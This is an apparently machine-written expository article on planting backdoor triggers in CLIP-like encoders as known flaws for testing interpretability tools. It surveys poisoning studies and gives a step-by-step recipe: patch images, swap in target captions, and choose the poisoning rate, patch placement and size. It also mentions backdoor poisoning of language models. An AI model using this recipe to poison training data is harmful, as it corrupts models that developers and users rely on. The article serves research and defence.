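# Planting known artifacts in CLIP-like image-text encoders

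## CLIP, shortcuts and planted artifacts

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, is a method for training a computer to relate pictures to words, and also the name of the models OpenAI trained with it and released in 2021. A CLIP-like encoder has two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Singh, Croce and Hein point out in *Perturb and Recover* (2024) that the image network is also an essential part of LLaVA, CogVLM and other systems that join vision to a language model.

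CLIP-like encoders learn from unchecked web images and captions, and some of the associations they learn have little to do with what a picture shows. For example, an encoder may treat a watermark as evidence for whatever the watermarked photographs in its training data happened to depict. Several research groups build methods for finding such associations. These methods are easier to test on an encoder in which a researcher has planted a bad association, because the researcher already knows what the method should find. The pattern that triggers this association is called a planted artifact.

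### How the two encoders learn

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the internet, using the text that accompanied each image instead of hand-made labels. Training processes these pairs in batches, and a batch of N pairs has N × N possible image-caption matches, of which N are correct. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, used batches of 1,024, so each image had one correct caption and 1,023 incorrect ones.

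The training loss is a single number that falls as the right matches become more similar than the wrong ones. In the form that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) give in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, with the similarities abbreviated, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

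Here $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between the embedding $f(x_j)$ of image $x_j$ and the embedding $g(t_k)$ of caption $t_k$, where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model learns along with its weights; a smaller $\tau$ makes a given difference in similarity count more. The first sum runs over the images and compares each image's own caption with all the captions in the batch. The second runs over the captions and compares each caption's own image with all the images. People call the loss symmetric because it includes both comparisons.

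A batch of three pairs, with invented similarities, shows the arithmetic:

| | "a banana on a plate" | "a dog on a lawn" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| dog photo | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| bus photo | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With τ = 0.1, dividing the banana row by τ gives 3, 1 and 1, whose exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 2.72. The right caption's share is 20.09 / 25.52 = 0.787, and the negative logarithm of that share, 0.240, is the row's term in the loss. The dog and bus rows each have a share of 0.665 and a term of 0.408. The columns have shares of 0.844, 0.787 and 0.422, and terms of 0.170, 0.240 and 0.862. The six terms add up to about 2.33, and dividing by 2N = 6 gives a loss of 0.388. An encoder that could not tell the three pairs apart would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10.

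The bus caption's term is the largest of the six, at more than a third of their sum. Each photo is closest to its own caption, so the rows show no problem. But the dog photo is as close to the bus caption as the bus photo is, which shows only in that caption's column.

Now suppose that every bus photo in the training data carries the logo of one picture agency, and that no other photo does. If the image encoder starts to respond to the logo, and this raises the similarity between the bus photo and its caption from 0.20 to 0.30, the loss drops to 0.272. The loss would drop by the same amount if the encoder had instead learned to recognise the shape of a bus and this had raised the similarity equally. The loss depends only on the similarities, so the encoder can lower it by using any property of the pixels that raises the similarity between images and their own captions.

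### Two ways to read the encoder

A CLIP-like encoder outputs an embedding, which users usually turn into a classification in one of two ways.

A zero-shot classifier needs no further training. The user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and runs the descriptions through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. OpenAI prepared 80 sentence templates for writing these descriptions for CLIP. The wording affects accuracy. *BadEncoder* (2021), a study that plants triggers in pretrained image encoders, used "a traffic sign photo of a ..." for road signs because it was more accurate than "a photo of a ...".

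A linear probe does without the text encoder. The user freezes the image encoder, computes embeddings for a set of labelled images and fits a linear classifier to them, meaning one set of weights per class. Carlini and Terzis fitted theirs on 50,000 ImageNet images. (ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.)

The zero-shot classifier and the linear probe can give different results for the same encoder. Carlini and Terzis found that a planted trigger could control the zero-shot classifier while a linear probe on the same embeddings stayed largely unaffected, and they left the reason open. One plausible explanation is that the probe is fitted to ordinary photographs, so its weights need not depend on the direction in which the trigger moves an embedding. But a probe can also learn a shortcut from its own labelled images. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025),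 in *From What to How*, found linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings less robust to spurious correlations than classification by text embeddings. A claim that an encoder has a planted artifact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the readout.

### Shortcuts and backdoors

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training target but is not what the task is about. Relying on a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's posture. The agency logo on the bus photos is both a shortcut and an artifact, which is a visual pattern, such as a patch, watermark or logo, that does not belong to the concept it comes to predict.

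A backdoor is a planted association by which the model treats any image that carries a certain pattern as one chosen target. The pattern is the trigger, and the target concept is the concept towards which the trigger moves the image embedding. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch of 16 × 16 pixels on images of 224 × 224, which covers about half a percent of the picture; when Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, their target concept was "banana". They describe the act of adding a trigger with one formula:

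$$x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m)\odot x$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern, $m$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. A mask that is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere gives an opaque patch. A mask of 0.5 on the strokes of some letters gives a half-transparent watermark, and one of the triggers in the work of Singh and colleagues is just that, the word "Watermarked" in red. What makes the association a backdoor is that the trigger works on any image. If a researcher poisons the data so that one particular photograph gets the wrong class, there is no trigger, and the literature speaks of targeted poisoning.

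Backdoors and shortcuts have the same form but different origins. Someone chooses a backdoor's trigger and target and arranges for the model to connect them, whereas a shortcut arises because a pattern and a concept happen to occur together in the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, define a feature as any function that maps an image to 1 or 0 depending on whether some property is present, so a detector for cat ears and a detector for a backdoor trigger are both features. They argue that the two can't be distinguished in principle without assumptions about how natural image data are structured.

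Some of their examples are stronger than others. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels alone. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" when they put a hat on something else. This created a working backdoor even though the dataset looked plausible and every label was true. In another, they changed nothing in the training data and found that inserting a tennis ball into a picture was enough to get the answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to other animals got them classified as "deer". But antlers are part of a deer, and a tennis ball is the object that the class "tennis ball" names, so these last two examples show natural features that work like triggers without being artifacts. Huang and colleagues provide closer evidence for CLIP. They recovered a birthday-cake pattern from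 a released model, and nobody is known to have planted it.

A planted artifact that has the same form as a natural shortcut may still differ from it in strength. Khaddaj and colleagues measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when one more such image is added to the training set. Their method for detecting backdoors assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Where that holds, a planted artifact is easier to find than the average natural shortcut.

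### Why anyone plants an artifact

Suppose a method for finding spurious features searches an ordinary CLIP model and returns forty candidates, and people check them and confirm thirty. Three quarters of the reports were right, but nobody can tell how many spurious features the method missed, because nobody has the full list for a model trained on millions of uncurated image-text pairs. Starting from a list drawn up in advance does not solve this, since, as Dreyer and colleagues observe, predefined sets of concepts tend to leave out the features that nobody expected.

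Planting artifacts in a model provides a list of at least some of its flaws. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) applies this idea to image classifiers, using planted "trojans", also called backdoors. Its benchmark has 12 trojans of three types, with triggers that a person can recognise and name, and evaluates tools by whether they help people discover the trojans. A preliminary trial covered 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that matter for a prediction. These tools often failed to reveal the trojan even when the user had images containing the trigger. On a model with unknown flaws, the same failure could have been mistaken for evidence that the model had none.

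A follow-up contest, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), added four secret trojans to the twelve, with everyday objects as triggers. A chair in the picture was supposed to produce the answer "coho salmon", and did so 17.6% of the time. The strongest of the four, a potted plant meant to produce "punching bag", succeeded 40.0% of the time. Missing an association that the model follows one time in six is a less serious failure than missing one that always works, so the answer key should list each artifact's success rate as well as its identity. The organisers note that real networks have bugs that do not resemble trojans, and they offer the contest as a basic sanity check.

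Many methods worth testing on CLIP use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus a constant and a small error. Dreyer and colleagues use a dictionary of 30,000 directions, at most 64 of which are active for any one image. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. If so, a planted watermark might show up as its own direction.

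### Has the planting worked?

Before using a modified encoder as a test, researchers need to check that the planted artifact works and that the model otherwise performs as it did before. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images with the trigger that the model classifies as the target concept. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. A well-planted artifact produces a high ASR and leaves clean accuracy about the same.

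Judging whether accuracy is still "where it was" requires a comparison with an unmodified copy of the model. The backdoored models that Huang and colleagues trained with a small patch classify only 15% to 17% of ImageNet images correctly, but that alone doesn't show that the backdoor reduced accuracy, because the models were trained on only about 2.3 million pairs, very few for CLIP. Carlini and Terzis used much the same set-up with the full three million pairs of the same dataset and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy from poisoning.

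The ASR needs the same comparison, and people forget this more easily. *BadEncoder* reports it as the baseline attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the untouched model already assigns to the target. The trigger is a white square, the encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, and the readout in these figures is zero-shot.

| Test images and target concept | Clean accuracy, unmodified | Clean accuracy, modified | Triggered images assigned to target, unmodified | ASR, modified |
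|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, "stop sign" | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| Ten kinds of object, "truck" | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| House-number digits, "zero" | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The three plants have similar results in the last column, but planting added less for the digits, because untouched CLIP already answered "zero" on more than half of the images with the square. It was also right on only 11.73% of clean digits, hardly better than guessing among ten, so a general bias towards "zero" may explain many of those answers. Counting how often the untouched model answers "zero" without the square would separate this bias from any effect of the square itself. The 10.08% for trucks is less of a concern, because the ten classes are similar in size and about a tenth of the pictures show trucks anyway.

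Some patterns move embeddings even in a model with no planted artifact. An opaque patch hides part of the picture and adds the same content to every image, which should make any encoder's embeddings of those images a little more alike. Lettering is a stronger candidate. Dreyer and colleagues found that CLIP models have components tied to written words in images, so a watermark that spells a word could pull an image's embedding towards that word's meaning.

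Carlini and Terzis's backdoor z-score can detect this directly from the embeddings, without a classifier. It is the average similarity between pairs of patched images minus the average for pairs of unpatched images, divided by the spread of the unpatched similarities. In one of their poisoned models, two patched images had a typical similarity of 0.78, compared with roughly 0.1 for two unpatched images. Because both averages come from the modified model, the z-score also needs to be calculated on an unmodified copy as a control.

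Researchers can plant an artifact in a CLIP-like model in three ways. They can add image-text pairs with the trigger to the pretraining data, as Carlini and Terzis did, so that the encoder learns the planted association along with everything else. They can also take a pretrained CLIP model and train it further on data in which some pairs carry the trigger, as Singh and colleagues did to save compute. Finally, they can edit the trained weights stored in the model's checkpoint file until an image with the trigger gets the embedding they specified.

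## Poisoning a small share of the pretraining pairs

Planting an artifact during pretraining changes only the data, not the training procedure. The poisoning rate is the share of pairs that carry the planted association. Carlini and Terzis successfully planted a patch in CLIP at a rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs in 3 million. For comparison, they cite earlier attacks on supervised image classifiers that kept the labels true and had to alter about 1% of the training images on average.

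### Making the pairs

The recipe needs no access to the model and hardly any computation. With "basketball" as the target concept, it goes like this:

1. Choose the trigger, in their case the checkerboard patch of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Search the captions of the training data for the word "basketball" and keep the matches as a caption set.
3. Take ordinary images from the dataset, one for each pair to be planted, and overlay the patch on each.
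4. Give each patched image a caption from the caption set.
5. Add the new pairs to the dataset and train as usual.

In each new caption-swapped pair, the image has the trigger, and a caption about the target concept replaces the original caption. The text search is crude and also returns captions that contain the word but describe something else, such as a basketball hoop on a country house. Carlini and Terzis kept these because most of the captions fit the target concept and the method worked anyway.

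In symbols, with $p$ for the patch, $\oplus$ for overlaying it and $M$ for the number of planted pairs,

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x_i\oplus p,\;c_i) : i=1,\dots,M\},\qquad \mathcal{X}'=\mathcal{X}\cup\mathcal{P}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the original dataset, the $c_i$ come from the caption set and $\mathcal{X}'$ is what the model trains on. Because the new pairs join the old ones, the unpatched photographs stay in the data with their own captions. The encoder meets a photograph of a harbour once with a caption about a harbour and once, patched, with a caption about basketball, and the patch is the only thing in the image that accounts for the difference. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of how to remove backdoors from CLIP, alters 1,500 existing pairs in place, so its training data lack this side-by-side contrast.

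For targeted poisoning the recipe is the same, except that every planted pair contains the one chosen photograph and no patch.

### Why the change ends up in the image encoder

In supervised training the label is fixed, so a network can fit a wrong label only by changing how it processes the image. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. When a patched photograph of a harbour is paired with a caption about basketball, the loss falls if the image embedding moves towards the caption embedding, if the caption embedding moves towards the image embedding, or if both move towards each other. A researcher who wants to plant an artifact in the image encoder needs the image embedding to move towards the caption embedding.

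Carlini and Terzis pair one photograph with many different captions so that training moves the photograph's embedding, which is simpler than moving the embedding of every caption. This argument applies less clearly to a patch, because the images now vary as much as the captions do, but there are two reasons to expect the same outcome. First, the captions come from the training data, so each one also belongs to a real picture, and moving the caption's embedding away from that picture's embedding raises the loss on that pair. Second, the patch appears nowhere in the clean data, so the image encoder can respond to it without raising the loss on any clean pair.

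This argument is untested, because their experiments do not include a run with one caption repeated hundreds of times. We therefore can't tell how much the variety of captions contributes. The experiments did confirm that the text encoder can be attacked too, so a researcher who repeats a single template sentence has more reason to check which of the two encoders changed.

### How the encoder learns a pair that does not match

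Training adjusts the weights after every batch in the direction that lowers the loss. Take the part of the loss that compares image $j$ with all the captions in the batch, $\ell_j=-\log p_{jj}$, where $p_{jk}$ is the share that caption $k$ receives for that image (0.787 for the banana photo and its own caption in the earlier example of three pairs). Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial s_{jj}}=-\frac{1-p_{jj}}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial s_{jk}}=\frac{p_{jk}}{\tau}\quad (k\neq j)$$

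The pull between an image and its own caption is thus proportional to $1-p_{jj}$. For the banana photo, it is 0.213/τ. A patched photograph whose caption the encoder can't yet pick out of 1,024 has a share of about 0.001, so its pull is 0.999/τ, nearly five times as strong. The pull is weak for pairs the encoder has already learned, but stays strong for a mismatched pair each time it appears.

The contributions of all the pairs add up, so a strong pull from one pair does not by itself determine how the model changes. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, explain that pictures of dogs resemble one another, as do their captions, so their gradients point in similar directions and together move the model quickly. A picture of a deer with a caption about a truck resembles neither the deer pairs nor the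 truck pairs, so their gradients do not reinforce its own. They report that the similarity of clean pairs rises fast early in training and that of poisoned pairs rises more slowly. They also expect the mismatched image to drift away from other images of its kind, and the caption to drift away from other captions about the target, which would mean that the text embeddings also move at least slightly.

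To illustrate this, they trained on data that included 15 copies of a deer photograph paired with truck captions. During training, they looked up the closest caption to each image in a large random pool. Most clean images matched a caption of the right category, and the deer photograph matched captions that were not about trucks. However, this is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the model was trained with RoCLIP, their own defence, which works by keeping the deer and the truck captions apart.

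Every few epochs (passes through the training data), RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the most similar one in the caption pool. It trains on the original pairs in the other epochs, and it also varies the images and captions at random. This defence cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and that of backdoors to zero. The model still trained on the poisoned pairs in at least some epochs, and perhaps most, but that was not enough because the rest of the training undoes an association that doesn't come up steadily.

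Planted pairs that share a patch reinforce one another during training. The photographs under the patch differ from pair to pair, so their contributions to the gradient point in different directions. The patch and the target concept are the same every time, so their contribution accumulates over a few hundred pairs. This is a plausible reason why the encoder ends up responding to the patch instead of memorising the individual photographs.

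Three million pairs in batches of 1,024 make about 2,930 batches per epoch, so with 300 planted pairs only about one batch in ten contains any. Over the 30 epochs that Carlini and Terzis trained for, the model takes about 87,900 steps and trains on the patch 9,000 times, spread over about 8,550 of those steps. Only about 430 steps include two or more planted pairs, which then work against each other to some extent because the loss treats the basketball caption of one as a wrong caption for the other.

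### One chosen photograph, then any photograph

Carlini and Terzis trained on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), about 3 million captioned web images, with a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) as the image encoder. For targeted poisoning, they chose a random photograph from the validation set and a random ImageNet class, planted between 1 and 512 pairs, and checked whether the zero-shot classifier assigned the photograph to that class. Across 32 models, three planted pairs were enough in 40% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. With three pairs and 30 epochs, the photograph appeared with a wrong caption 90 times among 90 million presentations. In these runs, unlike those with a patch, a linear probe failed whenever the zero-shot classifier did.

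A patch has to work on photographs that the model never saw in training, and planting one takes more poisoned pairs. The experiment used 32 models for each of three doses, 150, 300 and 1,500 pairs judging by the plot. (The paper gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, but 150 in 3 million is 0.005%.) The patch was in the upper left corner in training and at test time. At 300 pairs, the attack success rate under zero-shot classification reached about 50%.

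It is unclear what the 50% measures. For single photographs, they measured the share of the 32 models that gave the chosen answer, and they say they followed the same protocol for patches. If so, about 16 of the 32 models had a working backdoor, and the figure has a standard error of about nine percentage points. An average of 50% could come from patches that work half the time in every model, or from patches that always work in half the models and never in the rest. A researcher who needs one reliable test model should therefore measure the ASR on many images in that model.

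### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models per setting is expensive, so Carlini and Terzis switched to the less noisy backdoor z-score for their further experiments and trained eight models per setting. With $u$ and $v$ as random images, the score is

$$z=\frac{\underset{u,v}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\langle f(u\oplus p),f(v\oplus p)\rangle-\underset{u,v}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\underset{u,v}{\mathrm{sd}}\,\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}$$

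where sd is the standard deviation. Their printed definition divides by the variance, and their own numbers rule that out. The similarities of 0.78 and 0.1 come from a model with 0.01% of the data poisoned, and they describe the gap between them as five standard deviations. That gap is 0.68, so one standard deviation is about 0.136 and the variance is about 0.0185. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, whereas the scores they report for successful plants lie between 5 and 6. Anyone who implements the printed formula will get numbers that look spectacular next to theirs and mean the same thing.

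Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so with this mean and spread the highest possible score on the corrected scale is 0.9 / 0.136, or about 6.6. An encoder would reach it only by giving every patched image the same embedding. A score of 5.9 would correspond to a similarity of about 0.90, and a score of 2.5 to about 0.44.

The z-score is an imperfect stand-in for the ASR because its formula does not include the target concept. Carlini and Terzis justify it by showing that the more similar two embeddings are, the more likely the two images are to have the same label. But if the patch sent every image to one tight cluster near "volleyball" when the target was "basketball", the z-score would be excellent and the ASR would be zero. Their two results at 0.01% suggest that something like this happens, since a z-score of 5, not far from the ceiling, goes with an ASR of only about 50%. Both numbers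 are useful for testing feature-finding methods. A high z-score with a low ASR would mean that the encoder responds strongly to the patch but does not reliably link that response to a concept. A sparse autoencoder might then find a direction for the patch without anyone being able to name what it predicts.

### Where the patch goes and how large it is

Carlini and Terzis initially expected that a patch in the same corner every time would be easier to learn than one that moves around. They trained 80 models with either a fixed or a moving patch and five different numbers of poisoned pairs, from 75 to 1,500, using eight models for each combination. At 75 pairs, the fixed patch was easier to learn, as they had expected, with a z-score of 2.5 compared with almost zero for the moving patch.

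The order reversed above about 300 pairs. Extra examples of the fixed patch helped only marginally, while the randomly placed patch became far more effective. The randomly placed patch also worked wherever it appeared in the test images, whereas the fixed patch became less effective when moved. The researchers call the reversal surprising and do not explain it. The encoder may learn to respond to a fixed patch only in its usual corner, while a moving patch forces it to recognise the pattern anywhere, which takes more examples but produces a more general feature.

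Watermarks and logos appear at different positions in web images, so a randomly placed patch in more than 300 pairs is closer to the natural case. If the patch was planted at a fixed position, testing it later in the middle of the image will underestimate its effect. The main result of about 50% comes from a fixed patch at the dose where random placement begins to outperform fixed placement, so random placement at a higher dose might well have done better.

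The patch-size experiments used eight models per size and 75 planted pairs. A 2 × 2 pixel patch did not work, but a 4 × 4 patch did, although it covers only 0.03% of a 224 × 224 image. Success rose up to 16 × 16 and then levelled off, possibly declining at 32 × 32, which still covers only 2% of the image. Because 75 was the smallest number of planted pairs used, a 2 × 2 patch may work with more.

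### Why another group got 100%

Huang and colleagues planted a 16 × 16 patch at the same poisoning rate of 0.01%, with the same dataset and the same kind of image encoder, and report an ASR of 100%. They present their attack results as a successful reproduction of Carlini and Terzis, whose figure is half as high. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Carlini and Terzis | Huang and colleagues |
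|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 3 million | 2.3 million |
| Planted pairs at 0.01% | 300 | about 230 |
| Target concept | random ImageNet classes | "banana" |
| Captions of planted pairs | training captions that mention the target | templates such as "a photo of a ..." |
| Optimiser and learning rate | SGD with momentum, 0.0002 | AdamW, 0.001 |
| Patch position | upper left corner | not stated |
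| Models behind the figure | 32 | apparently one |
| ASR, zero-shot | about 50% | 100% |

The number of planted pairs cannot be the reason, since Huang and colleagues used fewer. The captions are a strong candidate. Huang and colleagues paired the patched images with sentences such as "a photo of a banana", the same form that the zero-shot classifier uses, so training pulls those images towards the text embeddings used in the test. Carlini and Terzis did this for some of their single photographs, but for patches they used only captions found in the training data, so as to assume less about how the model would later be used. Their patched images moved towards a more widely spread group of sentences about the target, so the nearest of the 1,000 class descriptions may be that of a different class.

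The choice of concept probably matters too. Huang and colleagues chose "banana" because it is an ImageNet class that appears often in the captions. Many other ImageNet classes are dog breeds or bird species that web captions seldom name. An encoder with only 17% clean accuracy has learned such words poorly, so a patch can't be tied to them reliably. If the 32 random targets included some of these classes, they would lower the average even if the patch worked well for the others.

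AdamW may also have contributed. Unlike plain SGD, it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights that matter only for rare pairs can still move a long way. A single model also can't show how much results vary between training runs. Neither group tried to separate these explanations by starting from one set-up and changing one row of the table at a time. Until someone does, the best reading is that the outcome at a 0.01% poisoning rate depends on details of the experiment.

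### Count or share

Carlini and Terzis also asked whether the encoder's response depends on the number of planted pairs or on their share of the data. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs, so planting a patch in it would take 40,000 pairs if a share of 0.01% is necessary, but only 300 if that number is enough however large the dataset is.

Larger datasets were too expensive, so they made theirs smaller, varying its size between 50,000 and 3 million pairs while keeping the number of planted pairs fixed at 300 or 75. They always put the patch in the same position.

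| Planted pairs | Dataset size | Poisoning rate | Times the model meets the patch (30 epochs) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | 9,000 | high |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 9,000 | equally high |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | 2,250 | still high |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.00375% | 2,250 | weaker |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 2,250 | weaker |

With 300 planted pairs, the patch's success did not change when their share of the dataset fell by a factor of 60. The researchers conclude that once the model has seen a threshold number of planted pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the effect.

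The table does not establish this. Every row with a rate of 0.0075% or more shows a strong patch and every row with 0.00375% or less shows a weaker one, so a minimum share between those two values would also explain the results. Telling the two explanations apart would require diluting the 300 pairs to the rate at which the 75 pairs failed. That takes a dataset of 8 million, and the experiment stopped at 3 million. The results do rule out the simplest version of each explanation. Success is not proportional to the share, and a fixed number of pairs does not work for every amount of clean data.

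Their results on a second dataset also leave open whether success depends on the share or the number of planted pairs. In a subset of YFCC with 15 million captioned images from the web, planting 15 pairs about one photograph succeeded 20% of the time, while planting the same share in the smaller dataset, three pairs in 3 million, succeeded 40% of the time. The rates should have been equal if only the share mattered, and higher with 15 pairs if only the number did. However, the datasets differ in content as well as size, and each rate comes from 32 models, so chance could explain part of the 20-point gap.

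*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) provides better evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters. It plants associations through the captions, leaves the images unpatched, and keeps the poisoned share fixed while enlarging the dataset, on both CC3M and YFCC. Success climbs steeply once the number of poisoned pairs is large enough and then flattens, whereas it should stay level if only the share mattered. The paper interprets this as support for the hypothesis of Carlini and Terzis. However, a larger dataset at the same number of epochs also means more training steps and a better encoder, which may explain part of the climb. Whether image patches behave the same way as captions remains to be tested.

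The clearest result on this question is about language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that disrupts the output of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Despite this 22-fold dilution, the backdoor worked equally well in all of them, while 100 documents were too few. Models of every size picked up the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents. The number 250 does not carry over to CLIP, because a language model predicts the next token and does not have to pick one caption out of a thousand, but the number of poisoned pairs CLIP needs might also stay roughly constant as the model and its training set grow.

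That study also highlights how often the model trains on the planted examples, a third quantity besides their count and share. *CleanCLIP* plants 1,500 pairs in CC3M and trains for 64 epochs, so its models train on the trigger 96,000 times. Carlini and Terzis train for 30 epochs, so 1,500 pairs come up 45,000 times. The poisoning rate is 0.05% in both cases. Planted models are easier to compare when their descriptions give all three numbers.

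Few tests have used larger image datasets. Huang and colleagues repeated their patch experiment at 0.01% on CC12M, with nominally 12 million pairs, and on RedCaps, a collection of captioned images from Reddit. The ASR was 100% on CC12M and 96.9% on RedCaps, with clean accuracies of 27.1% and 29.9% respectively. So the method also works on encoders considerably better than the 17% models. But because the share stayed the same, the number of planted pairs grew with the dataset, to as many as 1,200 for CC12M, and the result fits both accounts. Nobody has gone much further, probably because of the compute required. Training one model on the 15 million YFCC pairs took about 600 GPU-hours.

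The uncertainty matters less to a researcher planting an artifact than to an attacker, because the researcher controls the dataset and can add 1,500 poisoned pairs as easily as 300. At dataset sizes where nobody has tested a fixed number of pairs, keeping the share at 0.01% or above is safer.

### Do larger models learn the patch more easily?

Carlini and Terzis reduced the size of the model as well as the dataset. In a model with 1 million parameters, the patch never worked. With 5 million, the outcome varied between training runs, with z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4. With 30 million, the patch always worked, with z-scores between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were also more accurate, so the models that learned the ordinary data better also learned the patch better.

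*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), a study of simpler classifiers, may explain the failures at the small end. It reports that a classifier has to become considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and that enough regularisation prevents this. In the study, the outcome depends on the share of poisoned data, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model. An encoder with 1 million parameters may have no spare capacity for a pattern that appears in one pair out of ten thousand.

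Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, appear to claim the opposite. They found that larger models need more poisoned images to bring the ASR above 90%. They studied supervised classification, and their main example was vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them as a sequence. They do not say which models or dataset they compared, and they left CLIP out of their poisoning experiments because they considered its training data intractable to poison.

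The two findings measure different things. Carlini and Terzis tested whether the patch worked with a fixed amount of poisoned data, while Guo and colleagues measured how much was needed to reach a fixed success rate. Model size also differs, since Carlini and Terzis used models of at most 30 million parameters, and Guo and colleagues put a standard vision transformer at more than 86 million. The findings could both be right if an encoder needs a minimum capacity to learn the patch and, above that minimum, needs more poisoned examples as it grows. Results from language models don't settle the question. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models generally learn harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster than smaller ones, but the Gemma-2 models probably show the reverse.

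The most direct evidence for CLIP comes from Huang and colleagues, who searched coarsely for the lowest poisoning rate that gave a high attack success rate. They used 0.01% for the ResNet-50 and 0.1% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where the patch succeeded 99.8% of the time. This suggests that the transformer needed up to ten times as many planted pairs, roughly 2,300 against 230. Targeted poisoning of a single photograph worked every time on both encoders at 0.01%, so the transformer could learn mismatched pairs at that rate but had trouble generalising from the patch. The two encoders differ in architecture as well as size, and vision transformers also tend to need more data to learn ordinary features. Many of the released CLIP models that people want to study use a vision transformer, and for those 0.1% is a more realistic starting rate than the 0.01% usually quoted in the literature.

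## Which artifacts take hold: patches, filters, watermarks and unchanged captions

Anyone who plants an artifact must choose what it looks like and how the training pairs link it to a caption. Carlini and Terzis put a small checkerboard patch on photographs and replaced their captions. Many natural artifacts differ in both respects. A picture agency's watermark, for example, can cover the whole photograph, and the caption usually describes the photograph correctly. Two groups have trained CLIP models on these other kinds of triggers and captions, and both choices strongly affected whether the artifact took hold.

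### Six kinds of trigger

Huang and colleagues planted six kinds of trigger in separate models, always with "banana" as the target concept:

- a patch of 16 × 16 alternating black and white pixels
- a blended image, in their case a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole photograph
- a periodic signal, which is a regular repeating pattern over the whole photograph
- a colour filter in the "Nashville" style, of the kind that photo apps offer
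- warping, which shifts the pixels slightly according to a grid
- an optimised trigger called BLTO (bi-level trigger optimization), which an image generator produces

A patch, a blended image and a periodic signal each add the same content to every photograph. The mask $m$ of a blended image has the same small value at every pixel. A filter or a warp computes new pixels from the photograph's own, so the change varies between photographs.

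Some of these triggers resemble things found on the web. A patch is like a logo or sticker, a blended image is like a half-transparent watermark, and a filter is like a particular camera's colour processing. The optimised trigger has no obvious natural counterpart, so it is a poor stand-in for a shortcut.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ResNet-50), 0.1% (ViT-B/16) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
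| Blended image | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Periodic signal | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Warping | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Optimised trigger | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Patch with unchanged captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |

The patch is the easiest artifact to plant. On ResNet-50 it worked every time with a tenth as many planted pairs as the other triggers, and it is the only trigger that came close to 100% on both encoders. The warp and the filter had low success rates on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but it might have learned them with more planted pairs. Its 12.2% success rate on the warp is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so it probably learned something about the warp.

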